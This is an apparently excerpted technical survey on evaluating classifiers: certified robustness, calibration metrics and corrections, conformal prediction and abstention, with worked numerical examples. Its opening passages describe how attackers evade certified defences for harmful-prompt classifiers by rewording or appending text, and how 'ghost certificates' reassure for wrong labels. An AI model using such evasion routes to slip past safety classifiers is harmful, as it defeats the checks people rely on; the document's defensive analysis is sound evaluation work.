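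Suppose a prompt has 100 tokens, each sample keeps 10 of them, and the classifier labels at least 95 percent of samples "harmful". If an attacker changes five tokens, 58 percent of samples contain none of the changed ones, so their labels stay the same. Even if the labels of the other 42 percent all changed, at least 95 − 42 = 53 percent of samples would still be labelled "harmful", which is still a majority. With six changes, the share could fall to 47 percent, so the certified radius is five tokens. If each sample kept 50 tokens instead, a single changed token would appear in half of the samples, and the method could certify nothing. Keeping fewer tokens gives a larger radius, but a classifier may not recognise a dangerous request from a tenth of its words.

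This perturbation set leaves out most of what attackers do. Rewording a request changes nearly every token, and many attacks append a long passage instead of replacing a few words. The method also separates structural tokens from tokens that carry meaning, and its radius counts only changes to the tokens that carry meaning. A certificate for one harmful prompt does not cover another prompt that asks for the same thing.

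SmoothLLM, an earlier defence, changes random characters in several copies of a prompt and takes a majority vote over the model's responses. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) points out that SmoothLLM's certificate assumes an attack always fails once k or more of its characters have changed. In tests with two kinds of attack, the success rate fell exponentially as more characters changed, but did not drop suddenly to zero. The paper proposes assuming instead that an attack with k or more changed characters fails with probability at least 1 − ε.

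The new assumption is more believable, but the guarantee now depends on ε, which evaluators estimate from known attacks. With nine copies, an attack that has a 0.2 probability of surviving the changes in each copy survives in most of them about 2 percent of the time. At a probability of 0.4, that rises to about 27 percent. A new attack may survive character changes much better than the known ones, so the result is closer to a forecast from attack tests than to a proof about every prompt.

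### Whether small radii matter

A radius of 1 on ImageNet covers turning one grayscale pixel from black to white, or changing 1,000 pixel values by 8 steps each on the 0-to-255 scale. A sticker on a stop sign is far outside any certificate in the table, because turning even a 7-by-7-pixel patch of a color image from black to white is a change of about 12. A slight rotation of the photograph is also outside, because it can change most of the pixels. *Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025) adds that users may think "guaranteed" means more security than the certificates provide.

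They also object that a certificate doesn't show whether an attacker has already altered the input. Suppose the original photograph has a certified radius of 0.5 for "stop". An attacker who moves it by 1.5 may reach an image with a certified radius of 0.8 for "speed limit". Both certificates are correct, because the regions they cover do not overlap, but the deployed system receives only the second image and reports a reassuring radius. *Certified but Fooled! Breaking Certified Defenses with Ghost Certificates* examines attackers who seek certificates with large radii for wrong answers.

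The certificate is still informative if something outside the network limits the attacker. If nobody can change a photograph by more than 0.5, and the received image has a certified radius of 0.8, then the original photograph is within that radius and would have received the same label. The label may be wrong, but the attacker did not cause the error. Without such a limit, the radius of the received image doesn't show that the label is safe to use. Usually nothing enforces a limit for a camera on a public road, so the assessor has to check whether one exists before relying on the certificate.

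Researchers are also trying to certify robustness to more realistic changes. *Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations* (2026) finds the pictures in a collection that are most similar to the input, calculates the main directions in which they differ, and adds noise only along those directions. The certificate can then cover larger changes of the kinds that occur in the collection, but it still doesn't cover a sticker that resembles none of them. The noise also depends on the input, so an assessor should check that an attacker cannot change the noise by changing the picture, a condition that Sun and colleagues had to certify separately.

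## Measuring and correcting calibration

A certified radius shows that small changes to a photograph won't alter its label, but the label may still be wrong. A road-sign system that must either act on a label or pass the photograph to a person needs to know how likely the label is to be right. Before its confidence can guide that choice, evaluators have to compare the confidence with actual results:

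1. Set aside labelled photographs from the operating conditions that played no part in training. Split them into a measuring set and a retest set.
2. For each photograph in the measuring set, record the model's confidence and whether its label was right.
3. Group predictions with similar confidence and plot each group's accuracy against its average confidence. This plot is a reliability diagram.
4. Calculate the expected calibration error (ECE) and a proper score such as the Brier score, with intervals for sampling error.
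5. If the calibration is not good enough, fit a correction on the measuring set.
6. Apply the correction to the retest set and repeat the measurements there.

### A worked example

Suppose the measuring set gives 1,000 predictions at three levels of confidence. The intervals are Clopper-Pearson intervals, as for failure rates.

| Confidence | Predictions | Right | Accuracy | 95% interval for accuracy | Gap |
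|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 200 | 110 | 0.55 | 0.478–0.620 | 0.05 |
| 0.80 | 300 | 225 | 0.75 | 0.697–0.798 | 0.05 |
| 0.95 | 500 | 425 | 0.85 | 0.816–0.880 | 0.10 |

On a reliability diagram, a calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal, where accuracy equals confidence. All three points here lie below it, which indicates overconfidence. The evidence is overwhelming at a stated confidence of 0.95 and marginal at 0.80. At 0.60, the interval includes that value, so the gap could be due to chance.

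The ECE weights each gap by the group's share of the predictions:

ECE = 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.075.

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. A right answer at 0.95 confidence adds 0.05² = 0.0025 to the total, and a wrong one adds 0.95² = 0.9025. The average over all 1,000 predictions is 0.176.

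Now suppose the developer replaces the confidence for every photograph with the overall accuracy, 0.76. The ECE falls to 0, while the Brier score rises to 0.76 × 0.24 = 0.182. Evaluators who looked only at the ECE would choose this version, although its confidences no longer help anyone decide which labels to check.

Subramani, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *The ACUTE Protocol*, give a starker example. For a model that is right half the time, always reporting 0.5 gives an ECE of 0, the same as an oracle that reports 1 for every right answer and 0 for every wrong one. Reporting 0.75 for every right answer and 0.25 for every wrong one gives an ECE of 0.25, even though it separates right answers from wrong ones perfectly. The Brier score ranks the three methods sensibly, from best to worst: 0 for the oracle, 0.0625 for the third method and 0.25 for the constant.

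### What the Brier score contains

The Brier score is a proper score, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true probability. It splits into two parts. The calibration part is the weighted average of the squared gaps:

0.2 × 0.05² + 0.3 × 0.05² + 0.5 × 0.10² ≈ 0.006.

The rest, called the refinement error, is the weighted average of accuracy × (1 − accuracy), here about 0.170. It is the score the model would have if it reported 0.55, 0.75 and 0.85 instead of 0.60, 0.80 and 0.95. A constant confidence of 0.76 has a calibration part of 0 and a refinement error of 0.182. The original confidences are therefore less well calibrated but more informative.

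With 1,000 predictions, the advantage of the uncorrected confidences over a constant confidence is not quite certain. The two Brier scores differ by 0.007, and a paired comparison gives a 95 percent interval from −0.001 to 0.014, which includes zero. A developer would need more photographs to show that the advantage is real.

Another measure, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), considers only the ranking. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. The example has 760 right answers and 240 wrong ones, which make 182,400 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 90,375 pairs, and 58,650 pairs are tied, so

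AUROC = (90,375 + 58,650/2) / 182,400 = 0.656.

Giving every label the same confidence yields an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking yields 1. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so halving them all would ruin the calibration but leave the AUROC at 0.656. AUROC is useful for deciding which labels to send to a person first, but it can't show whether labels with a confidence of 0.95 are correct 95 percent of the time.

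### How ECE misleads

A perfectly calibrated model almost never has a measured ECE of 0. If a bin holds n predictions at confidence p, chance alone makes its accuracy differ from p by an average of about

0.8 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

*Mixed neural posterior estimation for simulators with discrete and continuous parameters* (2026) uses this approximation to estimate the ECE to expect from a calibrated model. With 1,000 predictions in 15 equal bins, each bin holds about 67, and at a confidence of 0.76 the average gap is 0.04. The ECE is also about 0.04, because it averages the absolute gaps, so positive and negative gaps don't cancel. It would be about 0.013 with 10,000 predictions in the same 15 bins, and about 0.11 with 1,000 predictions in 100 bins.

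The worked example has only three large groups, so chance alone would produce an ECE of about 0.015, far below the measured 0.075. The same 0.075 from a few hundred predictions in 15 bins would be weak evidence of miscalibration.

Chance also distorts comparisons because it biases measured calibration error more for better-calibrated models, as simulations in *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores for Classification* (2025) show. If a correction removed all of a model's miscalibration, an evaluator with 1,000 predictions in 15 bins would still measure a calibration error of about 0.04 and would underrate the correction.

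Bins can also hide errors. Suppose a model reports 0.499 for 500 answers that are all wrong and 0.501 for 500 that are all right. With ten bins, a boundary at 0.5 separates the two groups, so the ECE is 0.499. With 15 bins, the middle bin contains both groups, its average confidence and accuracy are both 0.5, and the ECE is 0. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) uses a similar case to show that the result can depend on whether the number of bins is odd or even. It also points out that changing each prediction by 0.001 would make such a model perfectly calibrated, so an ECE near one half greatly exaggerates the fault.

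In the worked example, the choice of bins doesn't matter because every group is overconfident. Putting all 1,000 predictions into one bin still gives 0.835 − 0.76 = 0.075. Binning hides errors only when a bin mixes overconfident predictions with underconfident ones.

Finer bins reveal more calibration errors but add more noise. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) found that binned estimates of expected calibration error (ECE) can be too high or too low, and that adding bins doesn't always bring them closer to the true value.

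A finite test set can't rule out that accuracy jumps up and down between confidences of, say, 0.80001 and 0.80002, so no formula can fully solve the problem of estimating calibration error. Chatterjee and Barber (2026) state this limit precisely in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* for the squared ECE, the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy. If a model's outputs cover some range around 0.5, then for any estimator there are data sources that make its average error as large as 0.125, however many examples it uses. Every practical method therefore assumes, openly or not, that accuracy changes fairly smoothly with confidence.

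### Better estimators

The simplest correction, **debiased ECE**, subtracts the amount that chance would contribute to the squared gaps. For a bin with n predictions and accuracy a, that amount is about a(1 − a)/(n − 1). In the worked example, this lowers the calibration part from 0.0063 to 0.0057. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) points out that the usual estimate is too high by amounts that may differ between models, so models can be ranked in the wrong order without the correction. The debiased estimate needs at least two predictions in every bin, and it still misses errors that cancel within a bin. *A Confidence Interval for the ℓ2 Expected Calibration Error* (2024) provides an interval for this kind of estimate.

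**Smooth ECE** replaces the bins with weighted averages over predictions of similar confidence, and chooses the averaging width from the data. This removes the jumps at bin boundaries. But Subramani and colleagues found that it also gives a perfect score to a constant prediction.

To compute rankECE, Chatterjee and Barber sort the predictions by confidence and subtract each prediction's confidence from its outcome. They then multiply each difference by its neighbour and average the products. In a calibrated model, neighbouring differences are independent and average zero, so the products also average zero. Where a model is overconfident, the differences tend to be negative, so their products tend to be positive.

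On average, this measure never exceeds the true squared ECE, and it has no bins to choose. But with 1,000 predictions, the formula guarantees with 95 percent probability only that the estimate is within 0.097 of its average, while the quantity in the worked example is 0.006. Guaranteeing an error of at most 0.005 takes about 370,000 predictions. Because the guarantee covers the worst case, the estimate will usually be much closer to its average than these figures suggest.

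The **distance from calibration** is the smallest average change to the predictions that would make the model perfectly calibrated. For the model that reports 0.499 and 0.501, it is at most 0.001, since moving every prediction to 0.5 is enough. This fits most people's idea of a small fault, but Qiao (2026) proved in *Computational and Statistical Hardness of Calibration Distance* that computing the distance exactly is NP-hard, even with full knowledge of the data source.

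### Tests of calibration

A formal test asks whether a calibrated model could plausibly have produced the results. *Classifier Calibration* (2021), a survey, describes a resampling test that needs only the recorded confidences:

1. Keep the confidences fixed and draw imaginary outcomes that match them, so that an answer at 0.80 is right with probability 0.80.
2. Calculate the ECE of the imaginary results.
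3. Repeat this 1,000 times.
4. Find the share of imaginary ECEs that exceed the real one. If it is below 5 percent, reject the claim that the model is calibrated.

In the survey's toy example, the share was about 1.6 percent, so the model failed. In the worked example here, the imaginary ECEs would average about 0.015, and almost none would reach 0.075.

The Hosmer-Lemeshow test, which *A calibration test for evaluating set-based epistemic uncertainty representations* (2025) also describes, compares the expected and observed numbers of right answers in each group. It divides each group's squared difference by n × p × (1 − p) and adds the results. The group at 0.95 should have had 475 right answers but had 425, which gives 50²/23.75 = 105. The other groups add 2.1 and 4.7. The total of 112 is far above 7.8, which a calibrated model with three groups would exceed only 5 percent of the time.

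*Calibration tests in multi-class classification* (2019) describes resampling tests based on the standard ECE as unreliable and proposes tests that compare pairs of predictions without binning them. In *T-Cal* (2022), Lee, Huang and colleagues proved that any calibration test can detect miscalibration only if the true probabilities vary smoothly enough with the predictions.

A model can pass a calibration test and still be miscalibrated. With only 200 predictions at 0.60, a test can easily miss a real gap of five percentage points, while a test on millions of predictions will reject a model for a gap of a tenth of a point, which is too small to matter. Evaluators should therefore report the size of the error and its confidence interval along with the test result.

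### All the classes

The ECE in the worked example covers only the label the model chose. The model also gives a probability to every other label, and a system may use those probabilities, for instance by braking when "stop" has a probability as low as 10 percent. A class-wise measure takes one class at a time and compares its stated probability with how often the class occurs, whether or not the model chose it. This measure needs enough examples of each class. If yield signs make up 1 percent of 1,000 photographs, the measure for "yield" depends on about ten signs.

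Full calibration is stricter still. Among all photographs that get the probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 for "stop", "yield" and "speed limit", those signs must appear 70, 20 and 10 percent of the time. The number of possible lists of probabilities grows quickly with the number of classes. In steps of a tenth, there are 66 lists for three classes and 92,378 for ten. *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration* (2024) proved that distinguishing a fully calibrated model from one far from calibrated can take a number of samples exponential in the number of classes. Weaker definitions are more practical. *Sample-efficient Multiclass Calibration under ℓp Error* (2025) notes that if only each bin's error has to be small, rather than the total over all bins, the number of samples needed to find a calibrated predictor is polynomial in the number of classes.

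### How many examples verification takes

Theory describes how the required number of examples grows as the permitted error ε shrinks. The last column omits constant factors, so it shows relative difficulty rather than a sample size to plan for.

| What the evaluator wants | Growth | At ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth calibration error, within ε | 1/ε² | 10,000 |
| Distance from calibration, not overestimated by more than ε | 1/ε³ | 1,000,000 |
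| Distance from calibration, within ε in both directions | At least the square root of the number of possible inputs, divided by ε | Out of reach for photographs |

The last two rows come from Qiao. The smooth calibration error compares confidence with outcomes using only weightings that change gradually with confidence, so it ignores sudden jumps. This makes it easier to estimate, and Qiao notes that a linear program can compute it. It is the better choice for most evaluators, because estimating the exact distance would take far more data and add little information.

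### Temperature scaling and other corrections

**Temperature scaling** divides all of the model's scores by one number T before the softmax:

probabilities = softmax(scores / T).

The developer chooses the T that gives the measuring set's correct labels the highest likelihood. For the scores 4, 2 and 1 from the road-sign classifier, T = 1 leaves the confidence at 0.844. With T = 2 the scores become 2, 1 and 0.5, and the confidence falls to 0.629. With T = 0.5 the confidence rises to 0.980, and the predicted label is the same in all three cases.

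If the worked example came from a two-class model, a confidence of 0.95 would correspond to a score difference of ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94. Dividing by the best T, about 1.6, lowers the difference to 1.84 and the confidence to 0.86. The other two confidences fall from 0.80 to 0.70 and from 0.60 to 0.56. The ECE falls from 0.075 to 0.023 and the Brier score from 0.176 to 0.170. The model is now underconfident on the middle group, where it was right 75 percent of the time, because a single T can't fit all three groups exactly.

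**Platt scaling** multiplies the score by a number a, adds a number b and converts the result to a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(a × score + b)).

The constant b in Platt scaling matters when a model is biased towards one answer. Suppose a fraud detector assigns a fraud probability of 0.5 to payments of which only 20 percent are fraudulent. Their score is 0, and dividing it by any temperature still gives 0, so the probability stays at 0.5. Platt scaling can set b to −1.39, which lowers the probability to 0.2. In the worked example, b makes almost no difference.

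**Histogram binning** replaces every confidence in a bin with the bin's accuracy. It would turn 0.60, 0.80 and 0.95 into 0.55, 0.75 and 0.85, and the ECE on the set used to measure those accuracies would be exactly 0. But the accuracies contain sampling error, so on a second set of 1,000 predictions the ECE would average about 0.025, compared with about 0.03 for temperature scaling. The retest needs fresh data because most of histogram binning's apparent advantage over temperature scaling disappears there.

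**Isotonic regression** fits a curve that never decreases but can otherwise take any shape. Suppose 72 of 100 predictions made at 0.70 confidence are right, but only 68 of 100 made at 0.75. Histogram binning would give the first group 0.72 and the second 0.68, reversing their order. Isotonic regression pools the two groups and gives both 0.70. According to *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025), it can correct any distortion that preserves the order of the predictions, but it overfits more easily.

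**Ensembles** average the probabilities of several networks. If three networks give "stop" probabilities of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.40, the average is 0.75, so their disagreement lowers the confidence. Ensembles often improve accuracy too, but they multiply the computation by the number of networks. Averaging well-calibrated networks doesn't guarantee a well-calibrated ensemble, because the ensemble can be more accurate than its members while its confidence stays moderate, so its calibration needs to be checked separately.

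### Which correction works best

*CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) compared dozens of corrections on nearly 2,000 model-dataset pairs and ranked them by how much they lowered the Brier score. A correction that sees only the model's probabilities can't lower the refinement error, so if the Brier score falls, calibration must have improved. Any information the correction throws away adds to the score, so a constant prediction can't rank well just by being calibrated.

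In this comparison, a correction's win rate is the share of its competitors that it beats on a typical task, and the uncorrected model counts as a competitor. For vision models with many classes, the uncorrected model's win rate was below 0.2 and the best correction's was almost 0.95. Correction gained little for older kinds of two-class model on tabular data, where the uncorrected model's win rate was about 0.5 and the best correction's was about 0.6.

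Smooth corrections beat binning methods. Binning methods did well on a 15-bin ECE but often made the Brier score worse, so a developer who judged them by ECE would have picked methods that damage the predictions. Platt scaling and two close relatives were among the best methods for two-class problems.

Structured matrix scaling, which adjusts each class's score using the scores of all the others, performed best when there were many classes. With 1,000 classes it has about a million parameters, so it penalises large adjustments. Plain matrix scaling has the same number of parameters but no penalty, and it barely improved on temperature scaling, which has only one parameter. *Structured Matrix Scaling for Multi-Class Calibration* (2025) had earlier found, on 104 two-class datasets, that simple and richer scalings did about equally well with few examples, while the richer one did better with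 more.

Other evidence favours isotonic regression. *The Hidden Costs of 99% Accuracy* (2026), a study of predicting which telephone customers will leave, found it the best method for four of five models built from decision trees. Training had given extra weight to the rarer outcome, which left the predicted probabilities in two clusters, and temperature scaling failed to correct them. Hekler and colleagues found isotonic regression and a smooth spline method better than temperature scaling on ImageNet. They used a version of isotonic regression that never changes the predicted label, whereas Berta and colleagues fitted a separate curve for each class.

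Temperature scaling is a sensible first attempt for a neural network when few spare examples are available, because it fits only one number and so is hard to overfit. If the reliability diagram still shows systematic gaps between confidence and accuracy, a developer with thousands of examples can try a more flexible method and keep it only if it lowers the Brier score on the retest set.

### Errors that correction hides

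A correction based only on confidence gives every prediction at 0.90 the same new value. Suppose a classifier labels 800 daytime photographs and 200 night photographs, all with confidence 0.90, and gets 720 of the daytime labels and 120 of the night labels right. Its overall accuracy is 0.84, so the correction changes every 0.90 to 0.84.

| Photographs | Accuracy | Gap before correction | Gap after correction |
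|---|---|---|---|
| 800 by day | 0.90 | 0 | 0.06 too low |
| 200 by night | 0.60 | 0.30 too high | 0.24 too high |
| All 1,000 | 0.84 | 0.06 too high | 0 |

The overall ECE is now zero, but the daytime confidences, which were right before, are now wrong, and the night ones are still dangerously high. The average gap within the two groups has risen from 0.06 to 0.096.

In *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes*, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026) looked for such errors without knowing the groups in advance. Their method learns to place inputs with similar errors near each other, then averages outcome minus confidence in each neighbourhood. They applied it to 12 language models on four datasets. In 18 of the 48 model-dataset pairs, the calibration error in the worst region was at least 0.06 higher than the overall error, and that region contained 41 percent of the test examples on average.

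Temperature scaling and isotonic regression improved overall calibration in these experiments, but often made it worse for examples that had been well calibrated. Correcting each region separately reduced the error in both the overconfident and the underconfident regions. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar describe their method as a diagnostic tool rather than a complete remedy, and so far it applies only to answers that are either right or wrong. In several model families the differences between regions grew with model size, so a larger model may need more calibration checks on individual subgroups.

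When the important groups are known, the evaluator can draw a reliability diagram for each and fit separate corrections. However, each group has less data, so its estimates are less certain. With 200 night photographs, the accuracy is estimated to be between 0.53 and 0.67. Forty equal groups would have only 25 photographs each, and an accuracy of 0.60 would be uncertain by about 20 percentage points either way.

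Multicalibration requires calibration within every group on a list, including overlapping groups such as "night" and "rain". *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) proved that learning a predictor with multicalibration error at most ε takes about 1/ε³ examples when the number of groups grows as ε shrinks, compared with 1/ε² for overall calibration. Ignoring constants, that is 8,000 examples rather than 400 at ε = 0.05. With a fixed number of groups, multicalibration also takes about 1/ε² examples.

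Calibrated multiaccuracy is a weaker requirement than multicalibration. The predictor must be calibrated overall, and its errors must be uncorrelated with membership in each group. *Calibrated Multiaccuracy* (November 2026) showed that meeting this requirement takes fewer examples than multicalibration, and fewer still if the predictor may use randomness. It would still reveal the fault in the day-and-night example, because the corrected confidences are too high for one group and too low for the other. It could miss a fault in a group whose low confidences are too low and whose high confidences are too high, because these errors cancel.

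### Current vision models

The common belief that neural networks are overconfident goes back to the networks that Guo and colleagues tested in 2017. Hekler and colleagues recount that by 2021, Minderer and colleagues had found that newer designs, such as vision transformers, were more accurate and better calibrated. This suggested that the problem might disappear on its own.

Recent image classifiers are still miscalibrated, but the error has shifted from overconfidence to underconfidence. In 2025, Hekler and colleagues compared three recent classifiers with three older ones on ImageNet. ConvNeXt, one of the recent ones, was right 86.2 percent of the time and had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.094. An older vision transformer was right 81.8 percent of the time and had an ECE of 0.038. Because the recent networks were underconfident, the usual correction of lowering confidence would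 have made their calibration worse. ConvNeXt's larger error was easy to correct with temperature scaling, which reduced its ECE to 0.016 and the vision transformer's to 0.021.

These results didn't carry over to medical images. On four datasets of about 800 to 110,000 images each, convolutional networks were better calibrated than transformers, regardless of generation.

In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025), Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues trained 420 classifiers for eight tasks, including reading mammograms and identifying animals. Classifiers that started from foundation models, already trained on huge collections of images, were consistently better calibrated than those trained from scratch. After further tests, the researchers attributed this to the earlier training rather than to the models' size. Training methods meant to improve calibration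 brought no consistent benefit once the researchers applied a calibration correction after training.

Ensembles that averaged the predictions of three networks improved calibration further in that study. Temperature scaling worked better after averaging for images similar to those used to fit the temperature, but better before averaging for images from other sources, such as a different scanner.

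More recent measurements also vary by model and field. *MVC-Bench* (2026) used photographs of the retina to test models that link images with text. Before correction, the ECE was 4.4 percent for one general-purpose model, 5.8 percent for a larger version and 6.7 percent for a model built for medicine, so specialised training did not guarantee better calibration. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) studied foundation models for satellite images. In one comparison, the ECE was about 3.6 percent on clean images, but temperature scaling fitted on clean images did not help with cloudy ones.

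A developer therefore can't infer a classifier's calibration from its accuracy, its age or its results on ImageNet. The road-sign classifier needs its own reliability diagrams, made using images from the city's cameras, and separate ones for day and night if it will run at night.

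## Guaranteed error rates, and what shift and attack do to them

Even after a good correction, a confidence of 0.95 is only an estimate. The owner of the road-sign system may want a guarantee that its output will omit the true sign at most 10 percent of the time. Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and collaborators developed from the late 1990s, provides such a guarantee for any classifier by outputting several labels when one isn't enough.

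### Split conformal prediction

Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, describe the most widely used version. A developer who accepts an error rate of α = 0.1 takes n = 999 labelled photographs that played no part in training, called the calibration set, and proceeds as follows:

1. Give each photograph a score, which is 1 minus the probability that the classifier assigned to the correct label. A high score means the classifier was badly wrong.
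2. Sort the scores and find the one with rank (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Here that is 1,000 × 0.9 = 900, so the cut-off is the 900th smallest score.
3. For a new photograph, calculate the score that each possible label would have if it were correct. Output every label whose score is no higher than the cut-off.

If the 900th smallest score is 0.93, the system outputs every label with a probability of at least 0.07. For the photograph with probabilities of 0.844 for "stop", 0.114 for "yield" and 0.042 for "speed limit", it outputs "stop" and "yield". If the classifier gives "stop" a probability of 0.98, the system outputs only "stop".

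The method also works for numerical predictions. For the remaining-life predictor, the score can be the size of the error. If the 900th smallest error is 14 hours, an estimate of 104 hours becomes an interval from 90 to 118 hours.

Coverage is how often the output contains the correct answer. Average coverage is at least 1 − α and, if no two scores are equal, at most 1 − α + 1/(n + 1). In this example it lies between 90 and 90.1 percent.

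The guarantee requires the 999 photographs and the new one to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of the 1,000 is equally likely. Independent draws from the same source meet this condition. Under exchangeability, the new photograph's score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000. The output contains the correct label if the rank is 900 or lower, which has probability 900/1,000. The argument uses no facts about the classifier, so the guarantee holds even if the classifier's probabilities are random noise, although the sets would then contain most of the labels and be useless.

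The 90 percent is an average over possible calibration sets, but a developer has only one. Coverage varies between calibration sets, following a Beta(900, 100) distribution with a mean of 90 percent and a standard deviation of 0.95 percentage points. About one calibration set in 20 gives coverage below 88.4 percent. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) stresses that the usual guarantee controls only the mean of this distribution, while the lower tail shows how often a developer draws an unfavourable calibration set. A developer who wants at least 90 percent coverage with 95 percent confidence can use the 916th smallest score instead of the 900th, though the prediction sets will be somewhat larger.

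### Coverage for groups and for single inputs

Suppose 80 percent of the photographs come from daytime and 20 percent from night, and coverage is 97 percent by day but only 62 percent at night. Overall coverage is 0.8 × 97 + 0.2 × 62 = 90 percent, so the guarantee holds even though the sets omit the correct sign for 38 percent of night photographs. Angelopoulos and Bates give an extreme case in which the sets always contain the right answer for 90 percent of people and never for the other 10 percent.

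A developer who knows which groups matter can fix this by calculating a separate cut-off for each. But each group has a smaller calibration set, which makes coverage less predictable. With 199 night photographs, the standard deviation of coverage is 2.1 percentage points. Separate cut-offs also work for classes. The class of a new photograph is unknown, but the system can compare each candidate label's score with that label's own cut-off.

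Ideally, coverage would be 90 percent for every possible input. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) recounts earlier proofs that no useful method can guarantee this without assumptions about the data. If inputs vary continuously, the calibration set almost certainly contains no exact copy of a new input, so the data can't rule out that answers behave differently at that point. A method that guarantees coverage there must produce intervals of infinite average length.

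Barber and colleagues then considered a weaker requirement, 95 percent coverage for every group that makes up at least 10 percent of the population. A crude solution is to aim for 99.5 percent coverage overall. Even if all the misses fell in one such group, they would affect only 0.5/10 = 5 percent of it. The resulting intervals are very wide, but Barber and colleagues proved that no method can do essentially better. Intervals can be narrower if the guarantee covers only a limited list of groups, such as patients of similar age. Researchers are still looking for useful compromises, and *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) is a recent attempt.

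### Declining to answer

A set with two labels may be no help to a car that has to act. The system could instead answer only when its confidence reaches a threshold, and otherwise pass the photograph to a person. This is abstention, or selective prediction. A risk-coverage curve plots the error rate among the answered inputs against the share answered. (The curve's name uses "coverage" for the share answered, which is a different quantity from the coverage of a prediction set.)

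The 1,000 predictions from the calibration example, with confidences of 0.60, 0.80 and 0.95, give three points on this curve.

| Threshold | Share answered | Error rate among answers | Upper limit on true error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 100% | 24.0% | 27.0% |
| 0.80 | 80% | 18.8% | 21.9% |
| 0.95 | 50% | 15.0% | 18.7% |

The upper limits are one-sided Clopper-Pearson limits. Each has a 5/3 percent chance of being too low, so all three hold together with at least 95 percent confidence. If the developer can accept an error rate of 20 percent, the threshold has to be 0.95. The observed error rate at 0.80 is also below 20 percent, but its upper limit is not. At a threshold of 0.95, a person must look at half the photographs.

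Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, extended this approach to deep networks. They used about 5,000 CIFAR-10 pictures to choose thresholds for a classifier that was 93.5 percent accurate, and tested the thresholds on another 5,000. Each threshold guaranteed a limit on the error rate with 99.9 percent confidence. With a limit of 1 percent, the classifier answered 78.6 percent of the test pictures and got 0.9 percent of those wrong. With a limit of 5 percent, it answered 96.0 percent and got 4.9 percent of those wrong.

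With a small calibration set, a classifier must leave many more pictures unanswered to get the same guarantee. *ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) used a CIFAR-10 classifier of similar accuracy, 92.9 percent, but only 1,000 calibration pictures. With an error limit of 5 percent, the best rule answered 84.8 percent of the test pictures and got 2.1 percent wrong, far below the limit. The difference probably comes mainly from the number of calibration pictures, and partly from Gogulapati's coarse grid of thresholds. Gogulapati also divided a 5 percent chance that the guarantee would fail among 315 rules, but this probably doesn't explain the difference, because Geifman and El-Yaniv allowed an even smaller chance per threshold.

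Gogulapati also measured how far a picture's internal representation lies from typical examples of the predicted class. Adding this distance to the confidence signals lowered the share of pictures answered to 80.6 percent. With 250 calibration pictures, no threshold on the combined score could be certified to meet the 5 percent limit. These results come from one classifier trained once, so they don't rule out that a better distance measure would help.

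Abstention depends more on the order of the confidences than on their values. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) compares classifiers with an ideal one that ranks all its right answers above its wrong ones. With this ranking, a classifier with 76 percent accuracy could answer 76 percent of inputs without an error. The classifier in the table gets 15 percent wrong when it answers only half. Rabanser and Papernot found that temperature scaling improves calibration but does little to close this gap, because it rarely changes the ranking. Methods that use more of the network's internal information, or combine several models, do better.

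### Controlling other kinds of error

A missed label is often the wrong measure of failure. A program that outlines tumours in medical images, for example, should miss as small a share of each tumour as possible. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, extended conformal prediction to any loss that has an upper limit B and never rises as the output grows. A setting λ controls how much the program outputs. With R(λ) as the average loss on the calibration set, the developer chooses the smallest λ for which

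n/(n + 1) × R(λ) + B/(n + 1) ≤ α.

The second term comes from assuming that the new case has the worst possible loss. With n = 1,000, B = 1 and α = 0.1, the average loss on the calibration set must be at most 0.0991 instead of 0.1. Exchangeability then guarantees that the average loss on a new case is at most α. If the loss is 1 for a missed label and 0 otherwise, the method is ordinary conformal prediction.

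Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on images of polyps in the gut, using 1,000 images for calibration and 781 for testing. They aimed to miss at most 10 percent of each polyp's pixels on average. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the average share missed was 9.87 percent, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points. A doctor may find this guarantee too weak, because a program that outlined nine of ten polyps perfectly and missed the tenth entirely would meet it.

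The error rate among answered inputs doesn't fit this method because it can rise as the threshold rises. If a stricter threshold removes 100 right answers and no wrong ones, the remaining answers have a higher error rate. The formula can fail badly for such losses. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) proves that the guarantee still holds, with a small allowance, if removing one calibration example barely changes the result.

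Angelopoulos tested this on ImageNet with 1,000 calibration pictures and a target accuracy of 90 percent among answered pictures. The estimated allowance was 0.006. Accuracy was very slightly below the target without the allowance and slightly above it with the allowance. A method that guarantees the accuracy with 90 percent confidence, rather than on average over calibration sets, was much more conservative. The allowance comes from resampling the calibration data, and Angelopoulos leaves for future work a proof that this estimate is reliable. Without that proof, the upper-limit method is the safer choice for a developer who has one calibration set and needs a firm limit.

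### When the data change

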